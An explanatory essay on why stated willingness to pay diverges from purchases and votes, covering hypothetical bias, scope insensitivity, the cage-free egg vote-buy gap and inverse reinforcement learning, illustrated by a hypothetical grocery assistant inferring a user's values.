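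The reviews also differ in which comparisons they accept. Murphy and colleagues required the same kind of question in both the hypothetical and the real version. They reexamined a 2001 review by List and Gallet, which had found that people overstate by a factor of about three. Two of its 58 ratios were 28.20 and 25.79, both from a study that asked an open question in the hypothetical version but held an auction in the real one. Those two ratios would contribute 0.93 to a simple average of all 58. Kanya and colleagues found that such differences in design were common, so some of the reported hypothetical bias may have other causes.

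Reviewers also disagree about how the kind of good affects the bias. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence of more bias for public goods, while the medians that Atozou and colleagues report are almost equal, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. Reviewers disagree about the kind of question as well. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, studied 131 papers and found less bias in choice experiments, where people choose between options with different features and prices. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which include choice experiments, overstated willingness to pay by more than direct questions did.

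Carson and colleagues compared contingent valuation surveys with estimates from behavior, such as what people spend to travel to a fishing site, in 616 cases. The survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioral estimates, so on average people did not overstate. But economists have to infer the value of the fishing from travel costs rather than observe what people pay for it, and that estimate can be wrong too. Carson also notes that published ratios cluster either near one or at very large values, which suggests that researchers on each side of the dispute could find studies to support them.

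If an assistant divides a user's stated amount by one of these ratios, its decision can depend on which ratio it chooses. Suppose a user says they would pay $2.50 extra for cage-free eggs, which cost $2 more. Dividing by 1.21 gives $2.07, so the assistant buys them. Dividing by 1.35 gives $1.85 and dividing by 3.2 gives $0.78, so with either of those ratios it doesn't.

A correction that is right on average could still be wrong for every individual. Suppose 100 people say they would pay $2 extra, and then 74 of them do and 26 pay nothing. The average payment is $1.48, so the ratio of stated to actual payment is 1.35. Dividing each person's answer by 1.35 would give $1.48 for everyone, which is too low for the 74 and too high for the 26. The Montana experiment suggests that hypothetical bias can follow this pattern, with some people paying what they said and others paying nothing. In that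 case, an assistant would do better to consider whether a particular user would pay at all than to discount everyone's answer.

The 21% figure for consumer goods may also understate the problem for ethical purchases, because it applies to the whole price of a product. Suppose the egg buyer says they would switch to the cage-free carton at any price up to $5, which is 21% above their real limit of $4.13. Since the other carton costs $3, *W* falls from $2 to $1.13, a drop of more than 40%.

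### Paying the same for 2,000 birds and 200,000

Even if hypothetical bias were always 1.35, a stated sum would be hard to use if it didn't depend on how much of the good people were getting. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, different groups said what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average answers were about the same. An answer of $50, for example, would come to 2.5 cents a bird in the first group and 0.025 cents in the last.

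Economists call this insensitivity to scope. In 1986, Daniel Kahneman had found that people offered only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. He and Jack Knetsch later argued that people who answer such questions are purchasing moral satisfaction. On this view, people will pay a certain amount to feel they have done good, and helping 2,000 birds is enough to give them that feeling. Consistent with this, the NOAA panel noted that many people offer nothing and others offer sizable sums, which is also how people give to charity.

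A simpler explanation is that the first few birds matter most to people. The panel doubted this was the full explanation, because it would mean people offer a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000.

Carson's better reply was that the respondents also learned that the deaths came to "much less than 1%" of the bird population in the first group, less than 1% in the second and about 2% in the third. Carson argues that many professional ecologists given those percentages would have treated the three cases alike. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more for the larger share. Carson also counted 30 other tests in which people offered more for a larger amount of the good. In two large surveys, on pollution off Los Angeles and a conservation area in Australia, people offered almost twice as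 much for the larger good.

These results refute the claim that people always ignore scope. They are weaker evidence that people respond to it enough, because a difference can be detectable without being a reasonable size. Whether "almost twice as much" is reasonable depends on how much larger the good was and how quickly people stop caring about additional amounts of it, which nobody can determine from the survey. Carson thinks people may have sensible reasons for ignoring scope, such as doubting that a government could deliver the larger project.

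If the egg buyer were insensitive to scope, the tradeoff rate would depend on how many cartons the assistant asked about. Suppose the user names $1.20 for one carton and also $1.20 for two. The rate for each day a hen spends outside a cage is then about 8 cents from the first answer and 4 cents from the second. An assistant that had asked only one of the questions wouldn't know that the other would give a different rate.

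Moral satisfaction is also less of a problem for an assistant than for a court. A court wants to know what the public lost when the birds died, and the good feeling people get from donating isn't part of that loss. The assistant works for the user, who may well want to pay for that feeling, which resembles what Sen called sympathy. But if one good carton a month is enough to provide it, the assistant would be wrong to multiply a single answer by 52 to get a yearly figure.

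### When an answer has consequences

Carson doubts that laboratory estimates of hypothetical bias apply to good surveys, because experimenters often tell people repeatedly that their answers will affect nothing. In a consequential survey, respondents believe that their answers may affect what happens and what they pay. In 2007, Carson and Theodore Groves described the conditions under which people have a reason to answer such a survey truthfully.

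The argument is short for the cage ban. Suppose the ban is worth *v* to a person, everybody must pay *D* if it goes ahead, and a yes answer raises the chance of that by *q*. By answering yes, the person gains on average

*q*(*v* − *D*).

This is positive if the ban is worth more to the person than it costs, and negative if the ban is worth less. So the person does best to answer truthfully, even if *q* is very small. But if *q* is zero, the person loses nothing by answering falsely, and may as well give whichever answer sounds better.

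The result depends on a yes-or-no question, a payment that nobody can avoid and an offer that won't improve if people refuse it. Without these conditions, people can have good reasons to mislead. When a charity asks whether people would donate to a campaign, those who want the campaign have a reason to say yes so that the charity starts it, and then let others pay. When a company asks about a new product, anyone who might want it has a reason to say yes, because they can decide later whether to buy. With a product already on sale, customers have the opposite incentive, since sounding less interested might lower the price. Samuelson predicted in 1954 that people would understate their interest in public goods so that others would bear the costs.

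The NOAA panel suggested testing the method by comparing survey votes with real ones. Economists have since done this for a few American ballot measures, including one on open space in Corvallis, Oregon. Carson reports that the survey results are close to the actual votes, and that they clearly understate support if researchers count "don't know" as no.

But a referendum is a weak test of what people would pay on their own. One vote almost never decides the result, so a voter can support a good cause at almost no expected cost, just as a survey respondent can. Surveys and ballots might agree because people use both to express an opinion. The egg buyer could vote for a ban that adds $2 to every carton and keep buying the $3 eggs until it takes effect. Those choices would be consistent, since a ban makes everybody pay. Carson's evidence therefore supports using surveys to predict votes much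 more than it supports using them to predict grocery purchases.

### Which corrections work

Some corrections for hypothetical bias change the survey itself. In cheap talk, researchers tell people before they answer that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask them to avoid doing so. Researchers can also remind people of their budget or have them swear to answer honestly. With certainty follow-up questions, researchers ask people who said yes how sure they are, and count the unsure answers as no.

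Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 and a median of 1.08 in the comparisons that used a correction, compared with 2.52 and 1.58 in those that didn't. The corrected and uncorrected comparisons often came from different studies of different goods, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap. Penn and Hu, who adjusted for some of these differences, found that cheap talk, consequential questions and certainty follow-ups all reduced the bias.

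In a 2025 experiment, researchers compared seven methods for reducing this bias with each other, with an uncorrected hypothetical survey, and with choices that had real incentives. Only the certainty follow-up removed the bias, though a method that used a default reduced it somewhat. Cheap talk, an oath, an "unsure" answer, repeated reminders that people could decline, and priming people to think about honesty were much less effective.

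*Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) makes the poor result for cheap talk less surprising. In the 172 articles it reviews, researchers use the term "cheap talk" for scripts that vary widely in length, wording and structure. The effects also vary widely, and only a minority of the articles make the script available. Because cheap talk isn't a single treatment, the claim that it works is hard to confirm or refute.

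One weakness of a certainty follow-up is that the result depends on the cutoff someone chooses. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would buy the $5 eggs, and 25 really would. If 25 of the 60 say they are at least 8 out of 10 sure, a cutoff of 8 removes the bias. A cutoff of 6 might leave 40 buyers, and a cutoff of 10 only 12. Even when the total is right, predictions about individuals can be wrong, because some of the sure people may not buy and some of the unsure ones may. Those errors cancel out in a company's sales forecast, but an assistant with one user has to predict that person correctly.

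Researchers also mean different things by "real" choices. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, found that 39 evaluations used experiments with real consequences as the benchmark, while only seven used choices people made in ordinary life without knowing they were being studied. They recommend that researchers always use at least one correction, but a survey that matches what people buy in an experiment may still overstate what they buy in ordinary life.

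### What carries over to a chat

The ratios in these studies come from people who named a price or responded to one. The statement "Farmers should not keep hens in cages" contains no price, so there is no amount to divide by 1.35. It is more like an answer to the open-ended questions that the NOAA panel distrusted, where "reporting a large response is a costless way to make a point." People often make points in conversation, and it would be odd to treat them as offers to pay.

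The panel also worried that people would tell interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. To test for this, it suggested having some people write their vote on a ballot and put it in a sealed box. A user can't answer an assistant in secret, because the assistant needs to know the answer to act on it. If the assistant has just spoken warmly of cage-free farms, a user who says yes may be doing so partly to be polite.

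A user who knows that an agent like Muse may act on a single remark has a reason to be careful, since a comment about hens could add $2 to the weekly shop. Another user could make the same comment to the same agent and think they were only talking about recipes. Under the theory of consequential surveys, the first user's comment deserves more weight, but the two comments would look identical in the chat log.

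An assistant's question can also reveal little about *W* if a yes commits the user to nothing. A user whose *W* is 10 cents might well say yes to "Would you like to see some cage-free options?" because, as with a company's question about a new product, a yes just keeps the option open. The assistant could instead ask, "Should I buy the $5 carton this week instead of the $3 one?" If the user expects the assistant to act on the answer, a yes makes sense only if *W* is at least $2, the difference in price.

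Asking users whether they would pay the shelf price reveals less about *W* than asking "What is the most you would pay?", but gives them less reason to misstate it. The second question could reveal *W* itself, but users have a reason to name a lower sum if they suspect that the store will see the answer and adjust its prices, or a higher one if they want to make a point about hens.

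## Why do people buy what they say they oppose?

In November 2018, 61% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. At the time, cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the eggs Californians ate, according to Vukina, Oh and Moschini's *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (2025). Economists call this difference between voting and shopping the "vote-buy gap". Hypothetical bias can't explain it, because the vote was real and changed the law.

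If voters and shoppers are the same people, many Californians voted to ban the eggs they were buying. Suppose each group's share of egg purchases matches its share of voters, and everyone who bought cage-free eggs voted yes. Cage-free buyers then supplied 14 of the 61 points of support, and the other 47 came from the 86% who bought caged eggs, so 55% of caged-egg buyers voted for the ban. Woolley's *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (2026) puts the vote at 63% and the share of cage-free and similar eggs at 30%, which would lower the 55% to 47%. But voters and shoppers may be different people, as Norwood (2012) suggests in *The private provision of animal-friendly eggs and pork*. If vegans voted yes and nonvoters bought the cheap eggs, support for the ban could exceed the cage-free share of sales without anyone being inconsistent.

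An assistant needs to know which explanation applies before it can infer what the egg buyer values. Some imply that the remark about cages is the better guide, and others imply that buying the $3 cartons is.

### How one set of values can lead to both choices

The simplest economic explanation is that hen welfare is a public good, shared by everyone who cares about hens. A shopper who pays the full premium for cage-free eggs changes only one carton, whereas a ban changes everyone's cartons and costs that shopper the same premium.

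Vukina and colleagues turn this into a model. Each person buys one carton. Let *p*₁ be the price of caged eggs, *p*₂ the price of cage-free eggs, and *u* what a carton is worth to the person as food. Let λ be how much it bothers the person, in dollars, each time anyone buys a carton from caged hens. If *N* other people buy caged eggs, the person's payoffs are:

- from buying caged eggs, *u* − λ(*N* + 1) − *p*₁
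- from buying cage-free eggs, *u* − λ*N* − *p*₂

The other people's *N* cartons bother the person either way, so they don't affect the choice. The person buys cage-free eggs if

λ > *p*₂ − *p*₁.

After a ban, nobody buys caged eggs and the person's payoff is *u* − *p*₂. Someone who buys caged eggs today is better off with the ban if

λ > (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 + *N*).

Suppose the premium is $1 and λ is 5 cents. Switching alone would cost this person $1 and relieve 5 cents' worth of concern, so they buy caged eggs. A ban would also cost them $1, but it would relieve 5 cents' worth of concern for every caged carton, including their own. The person breaks even on the ban if 19 other people buy caged eggs, and gains if more do.

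So a person with one stable set of values can buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. Both signals are accurate, but they put different bounds on λ. The purchases suggest that λ, which equals *W* for the person's own carton, is less than the premium. The vote suggests only that λ is above a much lower threshold. An assistant that accepts this explanation should rely on purchases when it fills the basket, and on what the user says when the user asks for help with a ballot.

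### What the California data can and can't test

Vukina and colleagues matched votes on Proposition 12 with 2018 store sales in 18,837 precincts. The average gap between the yes vote and the cage-free share was 47 percentage points, and cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen on average. Their model predicts a wider gap where this premium is larger, and a narrower one where more people don't care about hens at all or where concern varies more among those who do.

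The researchers couldn't observe concern for hens, so they used the share of voters in right-leaning parties as a stand-in for how many people don't care, and differences in income or education as a stand-in for how much concern varies. The gap was indeed wider where the premium was larger, but only by about 1 point for a premium one standard deviation higher. It was about 11 points narrower where the right-leaning share was one standard deviation higher.

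These results fit the model, but they would fit most other explanations too. Whatever the reason for the gap, people buy fewer cage-free eggs when the premium rises, and conservative precincts give less support to animal-welfare measures. The result for education may even count against the model, though the researchers count it as support. Their index is higher where people have similar levels of schooling, so under the model a higher index should go with a wider gap, but it went with a narrower one.

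The model's most distinctive prediction is that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers. As Vukina and colleagues acknowledge, a single election can't test this, because every precinct voted on the same statewide ban.

Woolley uses similar data to put a dollar value on the public good. Store sales suggest that the median shopper would pay only 11 cents a dozen extra for cage-free eggs, while the actual premium was about $1.06. Woolley then estimates what the ban would cost buyers of caged eggs in each precinct, and finds that each extra dollar of yearly cost lowered the odds of a yes vote by about 6 or 7%. This estimate uses differences in what store chains stock elsewhere to separate prices from local tastes. Without that step, cost seemed to have no effect on votes, perhaps because people who like premium food both live where cage-free eggs are expensive and favor the ban.

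From this, Woolley calculates that the ban was worth about $20 a year to the median voter. The voter would pay about $2.60 for their own eggs to be cage-free, and the remaining $17 or so is the value of changing everyone else's. But Woolley gets the $17 by subtraction, so it includes anything that makes people more generous in a voting booth than in a store. Woolley notes that if people enjoy the act of voting yes, the $17 is an upper bound on the value of changing other people's eggs.

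Woolley's estimate also shows a problem with using one number, λ, for both choices. At the time, Californians ate about 860 million dozen eggs a year from caged hens. Spread over that many cartons, $17 is two-millionths of a cent each. Someone with a λ that small would pay almost nothing extra for cage-free eggs, yet the median shopper would pay 11 cents. If λ were instead 11 cents for each of those cartons, the ban would be worth over $90 million a year to each voter.

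People probably value their own eggs and everyone's eggs separately. They may pay the 11 cents for taste, or for the satisfaction of not taking part. That preserves the main point of the public-good explanation, since the two values can differ without conflict. But it also means that we can infer very little about *W* from how a user voted.

### A vote on cookies

Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* describes an experiment with real food and money in which economists varied the number of people a ban covered. People chose among a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted, in groups of roughly five or fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

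*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen snacks with caged eggs voted to ban them. Because the researchers compared each person's vote with their purchase, this result can't come from voters and shoppers being different people.

In Vukina's model, if the premium is $1 and everyone else in the group buys caged eggs, a person supports the ban when λ is above 20 cents in a group of five or 2 cents in a group of fifty. The gap should therefore have been larger in the larger groups, but it was larger in the smaller ones.

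The result also counts against expressive voting, which means using a vote that probably won't change the outcome to state an opinion. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the outcome about three times in eight in a group of five, but only about one time in nine in a group of fifty. Expressive voters should therefore vote for the ethical option more often in the larger group, but these people didn't.

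The experiment is good evidence that people don't calculate the way the model's voter does. It is weaker evidence about California, because even fifty cookies contain very few eggs, and people may ignore the difference between five cookies and fifty but not between one carton of eggs and a state's entire supply. Participants may also have voted without thinking about their next snack. After the ban, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie, depending on the condition, bought none.

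People also support public action on other issues without acting privately. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, surveyed over 3,500 people about hypothetical causes. Most chose a combination of government action and their own donations, but nearly 20% said they would vote for a law but not donate. In AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, Norwood says most of this group wanted something done but wanted someone else to pay. Others thought government would do a better job than charities, or that taxes were a more practical way to raise money.

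An egg buyer who wants others to pay has a low *W* and would probably resent a $5 carton, but one who thinks individual action is ineffective might gladly pay $2 a week if the money did more for hens than switching one carton.

### Saying what sounds good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. If this bias explains why people buy what they say they oppose, an assistant should discount what users say about hens and trust what they buy.

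This explanation predicts that people exaggerate more about a product's ethical features than about its other features. Vukina and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Lai and Yue that found this pattern. Experiments and store sales agreed on how much people would pay for organic eggs, but the experiments gave significantly higher figures for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs. People who buy organic food for their own health may have less reason to exaggerate about it.

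Researchers can test for social desirability bias by asking people about others. Someone who wants to seem kind may say they would pay $2 extra for cage-free eggs, but has no such reason to exaggerate what the neighbors would pay. *Using inferred valuation to quantify survey and social desirability bias* (Entem, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey about species at risk that asked people how they would vote and how they thought their fellow respondents would. However, people can be wrong about others, and cynical respondents would make everyone look selfish.

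Social desirability explains what people say better than how they vote. Ballots are secret, so nobody can admire a yes vote on Proposition 12 unless the voter mentions it. Someone might still vote yes because it is an easy way to think well of themselves. But that voter isn't misreporting their values to anyone, so an assistant can't dismiss the vote as a show for others.

### Not knowing, and preferring not to know

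Some people who buy caged eggs may think they are buying another kind. When Lusk asked the public about the gap between how people vote and how they shop in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, 46% gave no usable answer, and 59% of the rest blamed a lack of information. Only 29% mentioned price. Respondents were guessing about other people's behavior, though, and may have blamed a lack of information because it is the kindest explanation.

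A Californian shopper in 2018 could easily have believed that hens were no longer kept in cages. Californians had voted in 2008 to ban cages in which hens couldn't turn around or stretch their limbs, and the law took effect in 2015, but farmers could still use larger cages.

If the egg buyer is misinformed, their words are better evidence of their values than their purchases, which rest on a false belief. Researchers or an assistant can test this by telling people which eggs come from caged hens and watching what they buy. In the cookie experiment, even among people who saw clear information about the eggs in each snack, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. Paul and colleagues found "qualified support" for the information explanation. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis on the same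 experiment, concludes that the data don't strongly support any explanation.

The wording of the information matters too. FoodNavigator-USA's *Animal welfare info makes consumers want to buy meat* (2026) reports that extra details about how farmers keep animals can make Europeans more willing to buy meat. Relative figures that show improvement reassure people, while absolute figures often contradict their expectations and put them off. California's 2015 rules required 116 square inches per hen. An assistant could truthfully describe that as at least a third more space than in older cages, or as about one and a quarter sheets of letter paper. If the user switches cartons after hearing only one of these descriptions, the new choice partly reflects the assistant's wording.

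Other people could easily get the information but avoid it. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, people could either take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the screen hid the stranger's amounts, but people could reveal them for free with one click. About 44% didn't click. When the hidden amounts were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

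A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covered experiments of this kind. On average, 40% of people avoided free information about how their choices affected others. When people could avoid this information, they were about 16 percentage points less likely to act generously than when they received it automatically.

Willful ignorance makes both a user's statements and their purchases misleading. A user who says they oppose cages but avoids reading the egg carton may buy differently once they know what the label says, so their purchases understate their concern. But they are also less willing to act on that concern than their remark implies. An assistant could distinguish this user from one who is merely uninformed by offering the facts without insisting. An uninformed user who cares would probably accept, while a user who declines may be avoiding the facts or may just be busy.

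### Habit, money and temptation

A user who taps "reorder" every week is repeating an old choice without comparing eggs, and they may have made that choice before they knew or cared about cages. If habit explains why their purchases conflict with what they say, a recent remark may be a better guide to their values than their orders.

Habits are easiest to detect when something interrupts them. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed parts of the London Underground and forced many commuters to find other routes. Shaun Larcom and colleagues found that about 5% of those affected kept their new route afterward, although they could have used it all along. Similarly, if the store runs out of the $3 eggs for a week and the user keeps buying the $5 ones afterward, they may have bought the cheaper eggs more out of habit than preference. If they go straight back to the $3 eggs, they probably prefer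 them at those prices.

Shoppers can also overlook products they would like. *Gentle nudges for increased animal welfare* (University of Bonn, 2026) tested two posters about animal-welfare labels in a virtual supermarket. Each poster changed what people bought, and the share of higher-welfare products was largest when both were shown. The posters may have drawn attention to the labels or suggested what a good shopper ought to buy, so the result doesn't separate inattention from social pressure.

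A limited budget is a different kind of obstacle, because a user who can't afford $104 a year for better eggs may have compared the cartons carefully. The assistant should rely more on this user's purchases when deciding what to buy at today's prices, and more on their words when judging what they would want if they had more money or the premium fell. A sale can test whether budget is the obstacle, since a buyer with a tight budget should respond to a discount that a buyer with no interest in hens would ignore.

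But a budget can't easily explain the vote. After a ban, a poor household has to pay the premium or go without eggs. Some voters may have expected a ban to make cage-free eggs cheaper, as a few of Lusk's respondents suggested, but Woolley notes that California's official voter guide warned that prices would probably rise. Poorer voters may also weigh prices less when they vote than when they shop. Vukina and colleagues describe a 2020 survey on genetically modified food in which people with low incomes supported regulation more than their willingness to pay would suggest.

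People may also want to buy better eggs but give in to the lower price at the shelf. For them, a ban works as a commitment device, which stops a person from making a choice they expect to regret. Their plans would then be better evidence of their values than their purchases. In 2010, Katherine Milkman and colleagues found that customers of an online grocer ordered a larger share of items such as vegetables, and a smaller share of items such as ice cream, when delivery was further off. An assistant could learn from comparing what a user orders for tonight with what they order for next week.

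A better test would be to offer the user a rule that applies only to them, such as blocking caged eggs from their own account. Someone with weak self-control has a reason to accept, but someone who supports a ban because it changes everyone's eggs does not, since the rule would cost them $2 a week without changing anyone else's eggs. Lusk's respondents rarely if ever mentioned self-control, and cheap eggs are much less tempting than ice cream. Weak self-control seems a more promising explanation for people who mean to eat less meat.

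### Does a good deed excuse the next purchase?

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterward. If so, criticizing cages makes the egg buyer feel freer to buy the $3 carton. An assistant then shouldn't treat either act as typical, and should look at what the user does over several months.

The cookie experiment counts against this explanation because people chose their snack before they voted, so the vote can't have excused the purchase. People could have voted to make up for the purchase, but that is a different explanation, in which bad behavior leads to good behavior.

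The research on licensing has also held up poorly. In 2010, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong reported that students who had shopped in a mostly green store in the lab were later more likely to cheat than those who had shopped in a conventional one. In 2019, Jan Urban and colleagues reported three failed attempts to replicate the effect on cheating. Irene Blanken and colleagues had already failed three times to replicate another well-known licensing study.

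In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies, Blanken and colleagues found that people behaved worse after doing a good deed, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. If that were right, a random person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than a random person who hadn't in about 59% of pairings, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the average to 0.18 and another to about zero. An assistant therefore has little reason to expect less ethical purchases from a user who has just donated to an animal shelter.

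### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that a person can have different kinds of preferences at the store and at the ballot. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he admits that he buys drinks in disposable bottles because returning bottles is a nuisance, yet urges his state senator to outlaw them. Vukina and colleagues recount a 1976 vote on a similar question, in which 64% of Michigan voters approved a law requiring refundable deposits on drink containers. At the time, returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

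Sagoff also asked his students about a ski resort Disney had planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would like to visit the resort, and few wanted to visit the valley as it was. Yet nearly all thought it would be wrong to build the resort. Sagoff argues that people ask what they want when they act as consumers, and what the community should do when they act as citizens. The citizen's answer is a judgment that can be right or wrong, and Sagoff thinks economists are mistaken to convert it into a willingness to pay.

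Sagoff's view differs from the public-good explanation, in which voters weigh the benefit of a ban against its cost to them. If voters were judging only whether cages are wrong, local egg prices shouldn't affect their support. Woolley found that higher costs reduced support, which is evidence against a pure version of Sagoff's view, though a citizen may reasonably think that a law should be affordable.

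Other evidence is closer to what Sagoff would expect. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey of 3,000 people in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, which all ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. When asked how much cheaper eggs would have to be for them to vote to lift the ban, 32.5% said that no saving would be enough. People who see the ban as a matter of right and wrong would naturally answer this way, though it is also an easy answer to give in a survey.

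Sagoff's view can also explain gaps in the other direction. In *A Vote-Buy Behavior Gap*, Lusk quotes a summary of his work with Kate Brooks, in which people's private choices implied stronger preferences than their support for a ban did. A shopper might refuse to buy something and still think that other people should be free to. Public goods and social desirability would normally make votes look more ethical than purchases, so neither explains this case well.

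Paul and colleagues were left with inconsistent preferences as an explanation after their other hypotheses largely failed. This is weak support, because almost any result would fit the claim that people have different preferences in different roles. A direct test would keep the eggs, the price and the number of people affected the same, and change only whether people decide as shoppers or as citizens.

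If Sagoff is right, an assistant shouldn't average the remark and the purchases into a single *W*. People normally buy groceries as consumers, so the purchases are the natural guide. But a user who says "I don't want this household to support cages" is applying a citizen's judgment to the groceries, and the past purchases don't show that the remark was insincere.

### Telling the explanations apart

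Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. Most of them predict that the person will keep buying $3 cartons, so purchases alone can't show which ones apply. The tests below change part of the situation, such as the price, the information or the number of people affected.

| Explanation | Test | Signal it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | Does support for a ban grow with the number of people it covers? | Purchases for groceries; words and votes for laws |
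| Social desirability | Do people report less concern in private, or expect less of others? | Purchases |
| Missing information | Do purchases change when people learn which eggs come from caged hens? | Words |
| Willful ignorance | Do people decline free facts, but buy differently if they get them anyway? | Neither, until the person has the facts |
| Habit | Do people keep a new choice after an interruption ends? | Recent words, or the first purchase after an interruption |
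| Limited budget | Do people switch when the premium falls or their income rises? | Purchases at today's prices; words if money is less tight |
| Weak self-control | Do people accept a rule that binds only them? | Plans made in advance |
| Moral licensing | Do people buy worse products just after a good deed? | Purchases over several months |
| Citizen and consumer | Do people choose differently in each role when the price and effects are the same? | The signal that matches the role |

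## Can behavior alone show what a person values?

An assistant with a year of a user's grocery orders still has to infer the user's values, because habit, a tight budget or a misread label could each lead to the same orders. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns behavior that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behavior and infers the reward function behind it.

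Early methods, such as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's in 2000, looked for the reward function under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Because people make mistakes, most later methods use a noisy-choice model instead, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability that a person chooses option *x* is proportional to

exp(*b* × *U*(*x*)),

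where *U*(*x*) is the option's utility to that person and *b* measures how consistently they choose what they prefer. If *b* is zero, they choose at random. As *b* grows, they almost always pick the best option.

### Careful and careless shoppers

For the egg buyer, we can measure utility in dollars. If cage-free eggs cost *d* dollars more than caged ones, the model gives the probability of buying them as

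1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*W* − *d*))).

Suppose the two cartons cost the same for a while, and the user picks the cage-free one 90% of the time. By the formula, *b* × *W* must then be about 2.2, but many pairs of numbers have that product. The user could be a careful shopper with a *W* of 20 cents and a *b* of 11, or a careless one with a *W* of $2.20 and a *b* of 1. These two shoppers' purchases would look the same until the price difference returned to $2. The careful shopper would then almost never buy cage-free eggs, while the careless one would buy them 55% of the time.

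Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how options rank. But the scale of the rewards does matter when an assistant is deciding whether to spend $2. Purchases at several prices would help, since the assistant could then compare the user's response to cages with their response to price. The formula in the Campbell paradigm avoids the problem only by fixing *b* at 1, which assumes that everyone is equally careful.

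The model also treats each mistake as independent of the others, and more purchases don't fix that. With *b* at 1 and a price difference of $2, each purchase of caged eggs multiplies the odds that *W* is $1 rather than $3 by about 2.7. Twenty purchases multiply them by nearly 500 million. But if the user just reorders last week's basket, those twenty purchases reflect one decision that the model has counted twenty times.

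### Any behavior fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty doesn't depend on the noisy-choice model. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes the person's biases and habits. They also assume the best case for an observer, who already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out why.

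Even then, the observer can't rule out any set of values, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior.

Suppose the egg buyer chooses caged eggs when they are $2 cheaper, and cage-free eggs when a sale cuts the difference to 75 cents. The natural explanation is that the buyer compares the cartons and has a *W* of perhaps $1.20. Three stranger explanations, adapted from Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs, predict the same purchases.

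| How the user chooses | What the user values | What would serve those values |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever they value | Nothing | Any eggs |
| Always takes the option they value most | Whichever carton they buy that week | The same eggs as now |
| Always takes the option they value least | Whichever carton they leave on the shelf | Cage-free eggs at full price, caged eggs during the sale |

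Observing the user's purchases at more prices wouldn't help, because each account can fit any further purchase equally well. The assistant also has no safe option, because whatever it buys, some values that fit the user's purchases would make its choices at least half as bad for the user as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists usually reject contrived explanations like these in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the user's behavior, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that produces the behavior alone. The three contrived explanations are nearly that short, because each adds only a line or two of code to the program for the behavior.

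A realistic account is probably longer, because it would have to include how strong the user's habits are, which labels they misread and how much a sale tempts them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. They argue that people disagree about which choices are rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, so no one can determine which choices are rational from a description of behavior alone.

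The result about reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse every value in any account of the user and have the planner treat each value as its opposite, the predicted purchases stay the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Preferring simpler programs therefore can't help us distinguish a user who wants hens to live well from one who wants them to suffer but always acts against that wish.

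These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the correct account is the shortest. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalizing only complicated values favors the account in which the user values nothing, while penalizing only complicated planners favors the one in which the user always gets what they want, which is close to treating every purchase as a revealed preference.

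### Which assumptions are enough?

People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. For example, nobody would seriously think the egg buyer is trying to harm hens and failing every week. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behavior. An observer can't learn these assumptions from behavior alone.

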